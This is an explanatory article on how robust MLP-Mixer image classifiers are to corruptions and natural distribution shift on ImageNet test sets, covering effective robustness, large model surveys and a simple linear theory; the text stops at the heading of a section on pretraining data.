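# Effective robustness of MLP-Mixers under image corruptions and natural distribution shift

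## What effective robustness measures and how an MLP-Mixer differs from other networks

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfish" or "parachute". For more than a decade the best classifiers have been neural networks, which use layers of multiplication and addition to turn the pixels into a score for each label. The multipliers are called weights, and training adjusts them on a large set of labelled pictures until the right label usually gets the highest score. A network tends to be less accurate on pictures that differ in character from its training pictures, such as noisy pictures, or drawings when it was trained on photographs. Researchers call a network robust if it loses little accuracy on such pictures. Effective robustness is a measure of this that compares a network's accuracy on the changed pictures with the accuracy expected of a network that does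 equally well on ordinary ones.

The MLP-Mixer, or Mixer, is an interesting case because little in its design is specific to images. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *MLP-Mixer* to show that image networks can do without both convolution and attention, which successful networks had relied on. An inductive bias, or prior, is whatever an architecture or training method favours before any data arrive. A Mixer's prior is weak compared with a convolutional network's, so it has to learn from the training images what convolution builds in. It might learn something else instead, which could make it perform better or worse on unfamiliar images.

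### The Mixer, step by step

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a basic kind of neural network in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. A Mixer consists almost entirely of small MLPs with two such layers. One version, Mixer-B/16, can take an image of 224 by 224 pixels as input.

The network first cuts the image into non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. (In general, an image of H by W pixels cut into patches of P by P pixels gives S = HW/P² patches.) It then multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a matrix of weights, the same one for every patch, to get a list of 768 numbers. This is called the linear embedding. The result is a table with 196 rows, one per patch, and 768 columns, called channels. Each row describes one place in the image, and each column records one feature at all 196 places.

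Each Mixer layer then changes the table in two moves. Token mixing works on the columns ("token" is another word for an embedded patch). An MLP takes the 196 numbers in a column, expands them to 384, applies a nonlinear function σ to each, and brings them back to 196:

new column = old column + W₂ σ(W₁ × normalized old column)

Within the layers, this is the only step that carries information from one place in the image to another. Channel mixing follows, and works on the rows. A second MLP takes the 768 numbers that describe one patch, expands them to 3,072 and brings them back to 768:

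new row = old row + W₄ σ(W₃ × normalized old row)

W₁ to W₄ are weight matrices. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. "Normalized" means that the numbers in each patch's row are first rescaled to a standard mean and spread. The "old column +" and "old row +" terms are skip connections. With them, each MLP computes only a correction to the table, which makes a deep stack of layers easier to train.

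Mixer-B/16 repeats this for 12 layers without changing the size of the table. It then averages the 196 rows into one row of 768 numbers, which a linear classifier turns into one score per label. Without the classifier, the network has about 59 million weights.

### What the Mixer lacks and what it keeps

A convolution slides a small window of weights, often three by three, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Most convolutional networks also shrink the image grid from layer to layer while adding channels, so they combine small patterns into larger ones.

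The token-mixing MLP connects every patch with every other from the first layer on, and its design does not encode which patches are adjacent. It can still learn that adjacency matters. Tolstikhin and colleagues plotted the weights of a trained Mixer's first token-mixing layers and found that some hidden units responded to the whole image and others to a small region.

The Vision Transformer (ViT), the best-known attention network for images, also cuts the image into patches and applies a shared MLP to each. To exchange information between patches, it computes from each image how much each patch should draw on every other patch, whereas a Mixer uses the weights W₁ and W₂, which are the same for every image after training. As a result, a ViT needs extra inputs that encode each patch's position, while a Mixer needs none because each position already has its own weights.

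An MLP-Mixer still has some prior assumptions about images built in. It processes images in patches of 256 neighbouring pixels, and its embedding and channel-mixing MLP use the same weights at every position, which is half of what convolution assumes. A Mixer also shares its token-mixing MLP across all channels, which is much less common. Tolstikhin and colleagues did this to save memory, and found that separate weights for each channel brought no noticeable improvement. The absence of convolution is a matter of degree, because, as they also point out, the whole design can be described as a "very special CNN" (convolutional neural network), with windows one patch wide for channel mixing and windows as large as the image for token mixing.

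An experiment in the same paper shows that the Mixer's remaining weak prior comes mostly from its patches. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained a Mixer-B/16 and a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, on images scrambled in two ways, each applied identically to every image. The first scramble reordered the patches and the pixels inside each patch. The Mixer learned exactly as well as before, as expected, because reordering the patches only reorders the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂, and training can find those weights as easily as the originals. The ResNet got much worse. The second scramble moved pixels anywhere in the image, so that a patch no longer held neighbouring pixels. The Mixer's accuracy then dropped by about 45%, and the ResNet's by about 75%.

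A network with a weak prior needs more training data. Trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million images), Mixer-B/16 reached 76.4% accuracy and the ViT of the same size 79.7%. The two fitted the training images about equally well, so the Mixer had overfitted more, meaning that it had learned more that held only for those images. With 300 million images from JFT-300M, a private Google collection, the largest Mixer came within 0.3 points of the largest ViT at the same image size. Mixer-L/16 scored 71.8% when trained on ImageNet alone and 84.8% when pretrained on JFT-300M and then trained on ImageNet. Anyone who compares the robustness of two networks has to account for differences this large in their ordinary accuracy.

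### ImageNet and its shifted test sets

Nearly all the evidence on this question starts from ImageNet, the dataset behind a yearly competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Its usual form has 1,000 classes and a separate set of 50,000 images, officially called the "validation set", which most researchers use as the test set. Clean accuracy is accuracy on those images, and shifted accuracy is accuracy on a test set from a different distribution.

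In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish synthetic shifts, which alter existing images by computer, from natural shifts, which use unmodified images collected in a different way. Of the six test sets that matter most here, only ImageNet-C is synthetic.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced **ImageNet-C** in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test images, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog, snow, low contrast and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test set. They ask researchers not to train on these corruptions.

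In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images for **ImageNet-V2**. They repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo site, similar upload dates and the same instructions to annotators. This is the mildest of the shifts, but the accuracy of the networks they tested still fell by 11 to 14 points.

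The annotators of the original ImageNet were told to accept only photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 mislabels 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

**ImageNet-Sketch** contains 50 black-and-white images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched the web for "sketch of" followed by each class name and removed the wrong results by hand. When a class had too few images, they added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, classifies 12% of the images correctly.

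Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built **ImageNet-A** from ordinary photographs that fool a classifier (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They downloaded images for 200 classes and discarded every image that either of two ResNet-50s classified correctly or nearly so. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. After a further step to vary the types of error, the team picked 80 by hand. The full set has 7,500 images, and people label about 90% of them correctly. Because the images were filtered using ResNet-50s, the trend on this test set bends at ResNet-50's accuracy.

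For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and camera angle chosen at random, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. On those 113, the classifiers they tested scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

For ImageNet-C, many papers report a score called mean corruption error, or mCE. Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

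CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

The mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average. A ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images.

That does not necessarily make it more robust than AlexNet. Its clean error is also much lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%, and one would expect some of that advantage to carry over to corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore proposed a second score, relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. By that score, robustness did not improve from AlexNet to ResNet and, if anything, declined slightly. The mCE alone therefore cannot show whether a Mixer is robust for its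 accuracy or only accurate.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues explain the general problem with two hypothetical networks. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one. The second scores 90% and 76%. The second network is more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points while the first network's dropped by 5. Its one-point lead on the shifted test seems to be what remains of its ten-point lead on the standard test.

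Comparing accuracy drops is also misleading, because a network's drop depends partly on its clean accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, AlexNet loses 12.5 points, ResNet-152 loses 11.3 and PNASNet, one of the most accurate networks of its time, loses 10.7. Drops on this test set shrink as clean accuracy rises, even for networks that nobody designed to be robust. A drop can also be smaller because the network is less accurate overall. One ResNet-50 in the ImageNet-R paper had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images with small alterations chosen to fool the network. Its gap between photographs and renditions was 43.5 points, against 56.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50. But its error was higher on both, at 25.1% instead of 7.9% on photographs and 68.6% instead of 63.9% on renditions. The gap was smaller because adversarial training raised the error on photographs more than the error on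 renditions.

What one needs is the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues write this baseline as a function β. For a network f with clean accuracy acc₁(f) and shifted accuracy acc₂(f), effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A network on the baseline has ρ = 0. One above it does better under the shift than its clean accuracy predicts.

Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits their networks well on ImageNet-V2, with shifted accuracy about 1.11 times clean accuracy, minus 20.2 points. ResNet-152 has a clean accuracy of 78.3%, so the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 66.7%. It scores 67.0%, which gives an effective robustness of 0.3 points. This is indistinguishable from zero, because a test set of 10,000 images leaves an uncertainty of about a point either way. If the two imaginary networks had earned their shifted scores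 on ImageNet-V2, the line would predict 68.6% for the first and 79.7% for the second. Their effective robustness would be +6.4 and −3.7 points, so the first would rank higher on this measure despite its lower shifted accuracy.

However, a straight line through raw percentages cannot be right everywhere. This one predicts a negative accuracy for any network with less than about 18% clean accuracy. Researchers therefore apply a logit or probit transformation to both axes before fitting. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and the probit is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both map the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line and stretch its ends, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. This fits the intuition that halving the last errors is hard. The main argument for transforming the axes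 is empirical. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which uses the probit, reports that either transformation makes the trends substantially more precise. Taori and colleagues fit their line on logit axes. Converting the line's prediction back into a percentage gives β, so effective robustness is in percentage points.

Two choices in this procedure matter for Mixers. The first is which networks define the line. Taori and colleagues used 78 "standard" networks, trained only on ImageNet and without any technique meant to improve robustness. These were convolutional networks, ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNet, so a Mixer's effective robustness is the difference between its accuracy under shift and the accuracy expected of a convolutional network with the same clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues warn that on other shifts the right baseline might depend on more than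 clean accuracy, such as architecture.

The other choice is which classes to count. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover 200 classes and ObjectNet shares only 113 with ImageNet, so the clean accuracy has to come from the same classes. A ResNet-50 gets 76.1% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes but 92.1% on clean images from the 200 ImageNet-R classes, where it has fewer similar classes to tell apart. Comparing its 36.1% on ImageNet-R with the first figure would understate the drop by 16 points. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also takes its clean baseline from the matching 200 classes and restricts the networks' answers to them.

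### Relative robustness

High effective robustness does not make a network useful. A change to a network can lower both of its accuracies and still lift it above the line, if shifted accuracy falls by less than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second quantity. If f′ is a network with some change and f is the same network without it, the relative robustness of f′ is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

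Relative robustness is the gain in shifted accuracy. It is unrelated to relative mCE, despite the similar name. Effective and relative robustness can differ greatly. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test of whether a classifier stays correct across nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5. On average, they were well above the line but labeled those frames less accurately than the plain ResNet-50.

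In the opposite and more common case, a network simply becomes more accurate and moves up along the line, so its relative robustness is positive but its effective robustness stays at zero. A change that truly improves robustness should make both positive.

A Mixer has no unmodified version to serve as the baseline for τ, so the natural reference is a convolutional or attention network of similar size trained on the same data. Then τ shows which of the two to use on shifted images, and ρ shows whether the choice of architecture had any effect beyond changing clean accuracy.

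### Two predictions

One could expect a weak prior to move a network off the line, since the older theory of learning under distribution shift allows this. As Miller and colleagues explain, the theory's guarantees typically only bound the gap between clean and shifted accuracy by some distance between the two distributions. When that distance is large, two networks with the same clean accuracy may have very different shifted accuracies.

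A Mixer could plausibly fall on either side of the line. It lacks convolution's preference for local, repeatable patterns, so it may learn accidental regularities of the training photographs that don't hold elsewhere, which would put it below the line. But that preference may also be a weakness. Many researchers suspect that convolutional networks rely too much on local texture, which sketches lack. Wang and colleagues trained AlexNet with a penalty for relying on small patches of the image, and its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.0% to 13.1%. If texture is the problem, a network that connects distant parts of the image from its first layer might fall above the line. However, AlexNet's gain was small, and a Mixer still begins with patches, which can contain plenty of texture.

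The rival prediction is that a weak prior only moves a network along the line relating clean to shifted accuracy. The Mixer's lack of built-in assumptions would then lower its clean accuracy when data are scarce, and its shifted accuracy would fall by exactly as much as any other network's would for the same loss of clean accuracy. The experiments of Miller and colleagues support this prediction, because many different methods share one line, even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image.

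Both predictions are compatible with a Mixer doing badly on shifted images. The Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone have clean accuracies of 76.4% and 79.7%, for which the ImageNet-V2 line gives expected shifted accuracies of 64.6% and 68.3%. If the Mixer were 3.7 points worse than the ViT on ImageNet-V2, that would therefore not be evidence that its architecture makes it fragile, but a deficit of eight points would be. The comparison also has to hold the training data fixed, since a Mixer pretrained on 300 million other images may leave the line for reasons unrelated to its prior.

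## Surveys of hundreds of models: how far clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

A Mixer's distance from the line is meaningful only if it is large compared with how far other networks scatter around it. Falling three points below the line is unusual if networks with equal clean accuracy rarely differ by more than one point under that shift, but not if they often differ by seven. Two large surveys measured this spread and provide a baseline for judging Mixers, although neither includes one.

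### One line for 78 convolutional networks

Taori and colleagues gathered 204 trained ImageNet classifiers, most of them published by other groups, and ran them under 213 test conditions. The conditions include seven natural shifts, 38 corruption tests at five severities each, and several adversarial attacks. Besides the 78 standard networks that define the line, the survey lists 86 networks with some technique meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. (These counts add up to 194; the paper does not explain the other ten.)

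On logit axes, the line through the standard networks has an r² of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. r² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 means every network lies on the line. On two test sets of single video frames, r² was 0.95 and 0.83. Taori and colleagues attribute the lower value to categories that match ImageNet's poorly, and perhaps to the small size of the video test sets.

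A high r² is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample runs from AlexNet, with 56.5% clean accuracy, to EfficientNets above 80%, and even a loose trend gives a high r² over such a wide range. For comparing a Mixer with a ResNet of similar accuracy, the distances of individual networks from the line are more informative. The survey lists these distances for ImageNet-V2, and they are small. Among the standard networks, effective robustness runs from −0.87 points for a widened ResNet-101 to +1.01 for GoogLeNet. AlexNet is at −0.28, and EfficientNet-B5, which is 27 points more accurate on clean images, is at +0.17. Seven years of changes in convolutional design greatly increased both clean and shifted accuracy but hardly changed effective robustness.

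On this basis, a Mixer within about a point of the ImageNet-V2 line follows the same trend as convolutional networks, while one three points away would be farther from the line than any model in the standard group.

Most of the 86 robustness techniques made no difference on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet either. The main exceptions on these natural shifts were some of the networks trained on far more data.

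### Corruptions are a separate matter

The same networks differ much more on corrupted images. Three standard networks in the survey have nearly the same clean accuracy: VGG-19 with batch normalization (74.2%), DenseNet-121 (74.4%) and the mobile version of NASNet (74.1%). On ImageNet-V2, their effective robustness differs by less than half a point. Averaged over the corruption tests, however, VGG-19 scores 37.9%, DenseNet-121 43.5% and NASNet 44.8%, a range of almost seven points among convolutional networks that were not designed to be robust. Their training also differed, so architecture may not explain the whole gap. Still, ordinary convolutional networks can score a few points above or below the corruption trend, so a Mixer that does the same is not unusual.

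Among the networks outside the standard group, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For ObjectNet, the correlation was −0.01. For these networks, corruptions were therefore a poor substitute for natural shifts, even though anyone can add noise to a test set and collecting new photographs takes months.

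Some networks have high effective robustness on ImageNet-C but little or none on ImageNet-V2. A ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the corruptions (Gaussian noise, low contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression) had an effective robustness of 13.3 points on ImageNet-C and 0.05 on ImageNet-V2. Another ResNet-50, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods of altering the training images, reached 14.2 points on ImageNet-C and −0.08 on ImageNet-V2.

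Results differ across natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, the second of these networks was 10.2 points above the line. The correlation with corruption robustness there was 0.35 across all the networks, but 0.76 across those whose robustness technique was not adversarial. On the two sets of video frames, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52. Corruption results therefore help somewhat in predicting robustness to renditions and video, but hardly at all for new photographs like those in ImageNet or ObjectNet.

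Training on the corruption that correlates best with a natural shift evidently does not make a network much more robust to that shift. Of the single corruptions, brightness had the highest correlation with ImageNet-V2, at 0.56. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightened images had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNet-V2, compared with −0.36 for a plain ResNet-50 from the same training setup.

A Mixer's result on ImageNet-C is therefore evidence only about corruptions. The model could have an advantage or disadvantage under noise and blur and still have exactly the ImageNet-V2 accuracy that its clean accuracy predicts.

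### Methods that know nothing about images

All 78 standard networks are convolutional and so share most of their inductive bias, which may be why they fall on the same line. Miller and colleagues tested a much wider range of methods, in about 100,000 evaluations of more than 3,000 trained models.

Many of these experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. It has several shifted test sets. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, like ImageNet-V2, are attempts to repeat the original dataset's collection procedure. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 synthetic corruptions. The table gives R² on probit axes for the shifts where Miller and colleagues report a linear trend.

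| Training data | What changes in the shifted test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images, same procedure (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | New images, same procedure (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images drawn from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images drawn from ImageNet (STL-10) | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.990 | 790 |
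| CIFAR-10 | Brightness (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | New images, same procedure (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered household objects (YCB-Objects) | New background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Satellite images (FMoW-WILDS) | Later years, worst region of the world | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos (iWildCam-WILDS), networks pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
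| Wildlife photos (iWildCam-WILDS), networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The fit is weakest for networks trained from scratch on wildlife images, where measurement errors are large. The score weights every species equally, and many species have ten or fewer test images.

The oldest models in the CIFAR-10 collection are the most relevant to the Mixer question. Besides convolutional networks, the collection contains nearest neighbours, kernel machines, random forests and logistic regression, all of which work directly on pixel values. A kernel machine classifies an image by a weighted sum of its similarities to training images. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the input values. In these experiments, neither uses information about which pixels are adjacent. Scrambling the pixels of every image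 in the same way would not change the distance between any two images, so nearest neighbours would give the same predictions. The Mixer that Tolstikhin and colleagues put through such a scramble lost about 45% of its accuracy. By that test, these methods have even fewer built-in assumptions about images than a Mixer does.

They nevertheless fall on the same CIFAR-10 lines as the convolutional networks. Miller and colleagues varied the settings of a ridge regression on raw pixels, a random-feature model and a ResNet, and trained the ResNet for 1 to 350 epochs. Changing the settings, the length of training or the amount of CIFAR-10 data moved the models along the line. The R² stayed above 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2, on CINIC-10 and under fog.

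This is the best evidence in either survey that a weak prior does not in itself move a model off the line. If convolution's assumptions kept networks on the line, nearest neighbours should fall far from it. The main reservation is that the pixel-based methods are far less accurate than modern networks, so they are evidence about the lower part of the line, while Mixers belong near the top. The evidence is also thinner on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues added a few classical methods to the collection of Taori and colleagues, and these fell fairly close to the neural networks' line on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The line predicted their accuracy less well on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and the paper does not establish why.

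Miller and colleagues also state a conjecture that a Mixer's results could refute. For shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, they propose that a single function, linear on probit axes, predicts every model's shifted accuracy from its clean accuracy to within one percentage point. The conjecture covers all architectures, provided the model was trained in the ordinary way, by minimizing average error on the task's own training set.

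The condition about ordinary training is necessary because making a model worse can easily move it off the line. Suppose we replace the answers of a ResNet-152, which has 78.3% clean accuracy and 67.0% on ImageNet-V2, with random guesses on one image in five. Its accuracies fall to about 62.7% and 53.6%. The straight line of Recht and colleagues predicts 49.4% on ImageNet-V2 for a clean accuracy of 62.7%, so the degraded network has gained four points of effective robustness while losing 13 points of shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues point out this general effect, which follows from the curvature of the trend on unscaled axes and the mismatch between the line and the diagonal. It is a good reason to be suspicious of high effective robustness in a network with unusually low clean accuracy.

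Neither survey tested the conjecture on a Mixer. The first appeared in 2020, a year before the architecture did, and the second, from 2021, has no Mixer in its model lists. Attention networks are almost absent too. The second survey's introduction includes vision transformers among the models that follow the trend, but the only transformer in its lists is a version of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web and lies well above the line on ImageNet's natural shifts. The surveys therefore include almost nothing between convolutional networks and methods that treat an image as an unordered list of numbers. A Mixer lies between these extremes, so one would expect it to follow the line as well, but this is only an inference.

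### Shifts without a line

Miller and colleagues found very clean linear trends for eight of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, including fog, snow, frost and defocus blur, with R² values of at least 0.94. They found no linear trend for several others. Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every pixel value, had one of the lowest R² values, at 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93, so the poor fit seems to come from the statistical structure of the noise.

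This matters for Mixers because ImageNet-C also includes Gaussian noise. When models scatter widely around the line, clean accuracy predicts little about shifted accuracy, and a large effective robustness may only reflect that scatter. Miller and colleagues found that many single corruptions show a more linear trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but they have no explanation for this. A Mixer's deviation from the line under a given corruption is therefore more informative on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and any report of such a deviation should include the scatter of other networks under the same corruption.

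Clean accuracy fails most severely as a predictor on Camelyon17-WILDS, where models classify small patches of lymph node tissue by whether they contain tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the shifted test set from another, which stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original three hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The R² was 0.40.

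Random variation between training runs does not explain the spread, since R² was 0.39 even when Miller and colleagues trained every model ten times and averaged the results. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet gave an R² of 0.05. Randomly varying the colours of the training patches, to imitate the differences between hospitals, raised R² to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over ten runs. All the models then had high clean accuracy, however, so it is unclear whether the trend would hold at lower accuracies.

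The test set may be part of the problem, because all the patches from the new hospital come from only ten slides. Many of them are therefore very similar, and a model that does badly on one slide misclassifies thousands of patches at once. To test whether this could matter, Miller and colleagues built test sets of 10,000 aeroplane and cat images by repeatedly altering a small number of originals. The fit was poor with very few originals, but R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as they used more. ImageNet-V2 should be largely free of this problem because its 10,000 photographs were collected separately.

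Clean accuracy can also be misleading when the test set contains near copies of training images. In an early version of the wildlife dataset, photographs were assigned at random to the training set and the clean test set. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, so near copies ended up in both. Fine-tuned networks all scored high on the clean test set, whether they did well or badly at new locations, and the trend became almost vertical. The linear relationship disappeared because clean accuracy no longer measured how well a network had learned the task.

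### The bend in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50s got wrong, so as clean accuracy increases, accuracy on ImageNet-A stays nearly flat and then rises steeply. Networks that are less accurate than a ResNet-50 on clean images score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. For more accurate networks, Taori and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of clean accuracy comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

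A single straight line fitted to data with such a bend would run too high in the middle, around ResNet-50's accuracy, and too low at the highest accuracies. Networks near the bend would then seem fragile and the most accurate ones would seem robust, regardless of architecture. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted one line on each side of the bend.

Even with two lines, it is hard to judge a Mixer on ImageNet-A. The Mixer-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone has a clean accuracy of 76.4%, almost the same as ResNet-50's 76.1%, which puts it close to the bend. Just above the bend, a half-point difference in clean accuracy corresponds to a difference of at least four points on ImageNet-A, so a small error in clean accuracy can easily look like an effect on ImageNet-A.

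The filtering may also favour networks that are unlike a ResNet-50. For example, if a ResNet-50 and two other networks, A and B, each classify 80% of a pool of 10,000 photographs correctly, the filter keeps the 2,000 that the ResNet-50 got wrong. If A is similar to the ResNet-50 and shares 1,600 of those errors, it scores 20% on the filtered set. If B's errors are unrelated to the ResNet-50's, it still scores 80%.

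The numbers are invented, but something similar happened with language models. When Swag, a filtered test of everyday reasoning, came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a new kind of language model, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues take this as further evidence that such filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a specific class of existing models.

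A Mixer whose mistakes differ from a ResNet's could thus land above the convolutional line on ImageNet-A without being any more robust. A good score there would suggest that the two networks err on different images, but showing robustness would also require supporting results on test sets not filtered with a ResNet.

### What averages and benchmarks can hide

Recent critics question the linear trend between clean and shifted accuracy. Many researchers had expected networks to learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that help on familiar data but hurt elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network that sees cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, then labels any animal on grass a cow. If such shortcuts were common, some gains in clean accuracy should lower shifted accuracy. The upward-sloping lines suggest that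 such trade-offs are rare.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, dispute that conclusion. They argue that the trend is an artifact of the test sets, because on many popular benchmarks the shift does not change the spurious correlations in a way that harms a network relying on them. Those benchmarks therefore do not test what they are supposed to. In the cow example, new photographs of cows from another country would still mostly show grass, so a network that relied only on the grass would still classify most of them correctly.

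ImageNet-V2 seems especially open to this objection, because Recht and colleagues deliberately repeated the original procedure and so probably kept most of its accidental regularities. ObjectNet is less open to it, since its photographers randomized the backgrounds and angles, and the trend there is nearly as tight. But random backgrounds are only uninformative, whereas the backgrounds in a set of cows on sand would be misleading.

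A second paper with the same first author, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows that a shifted test set can contain groups of images on which accuracy does not follow the line, even though average accuracy over all images does. Suppose a better network raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on seven tenths of the images and lowers it from 60% to 50% on the rest. Its overall accuracy rises from 60% to 71%, which hides the decline.

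To find such groups, the team developed a method called OODSelect. According to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, applied them to data from another, and looked for examples that the models most accurate in the first setting got wrong. The researchers separated out images that are hard to classify, to avoid mistaking difficulty for a spurious correlation. They found failing groups across widely used benchmarks and describe them as semantically coherent, meaning that the images in each group share some recognizable content.

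The coherence of these groups matters because a search for images on which good models fail will find some in almost any test set, as the ImageNet-A filter did, and a random assortment of them would show very little. But if the groups correspond to real kinds of images, the survey results are compatible with serious failures that overall accuracy doesn't reveal. For example, a Mixer and a ResNet could fall at the same point on the ImageNet-V2 line while one fails on animals in unusual surroundings and the other on objects with unusual textures.

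## Theory: when different models should fall on the same line

The surveys show that a ResNet and a nearest-neighbour classifier can fall on the same line, but they don't explain why. Miller and colleagues found a possible reason by exactly solving a simple case in which linear classifiers fall near one line regardless of how their weights were learned. Their calculation also shows which changes to the data break this linear pattern, and so where a Mixer's weak prior could make a difference.

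### A line from Gaussian data

Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each example x is a list of d numbers. The examples scatter around a mean of μ in one class and −μ in the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The shift changes the noise to γσ and the mean to

μ′ = αμ + βΔ

Here α scales the difference between the classes, and β sets the size of the shift along Δ, a unit vector in a random direction.

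A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 if the total, θ·x, is positive. For an example of class +1, this total has a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The clean accuracy is the probability that the total is positive:

clean accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖)

Class −1 gives the same value by symmetry. The probit undoes Φ, so the probit clean accuracy is simply the fraction in brackets, which we can call z. Replacing μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ gives

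probit shifted accuracy = (α/γ) z + (β/γσ) (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a line with slope α/γ. The second term depends on how closely Δ aligns with the classifier's direction θ. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so if θ is independent of Δ, the last factor is typically about 1/√d. With probability at least 1 − p, the distance from the line is at most (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/p) / d).

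In their simulation, Miller and colleagues used d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. A classifier with 84% clean accuracy has z = 1, so the line predicts a shifted accuracy of Φ(0.7), or 76%. The typical deviation is 0.05 on the probit axis, which gives a range of about 74% to 77%. The line exists only because the data have so many dimensions. With only 100 coordinates and the other values unchanged, the typical deviation would be 1.6, and the range would be 19% to 99%.

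Linear classifiers trained with logistic or ridge regression fell on the predicted line in the simulation. Nearest neighbours and random forests did too, although the theorem does not cover them.

### Architecture drops out, but pretraining data may not

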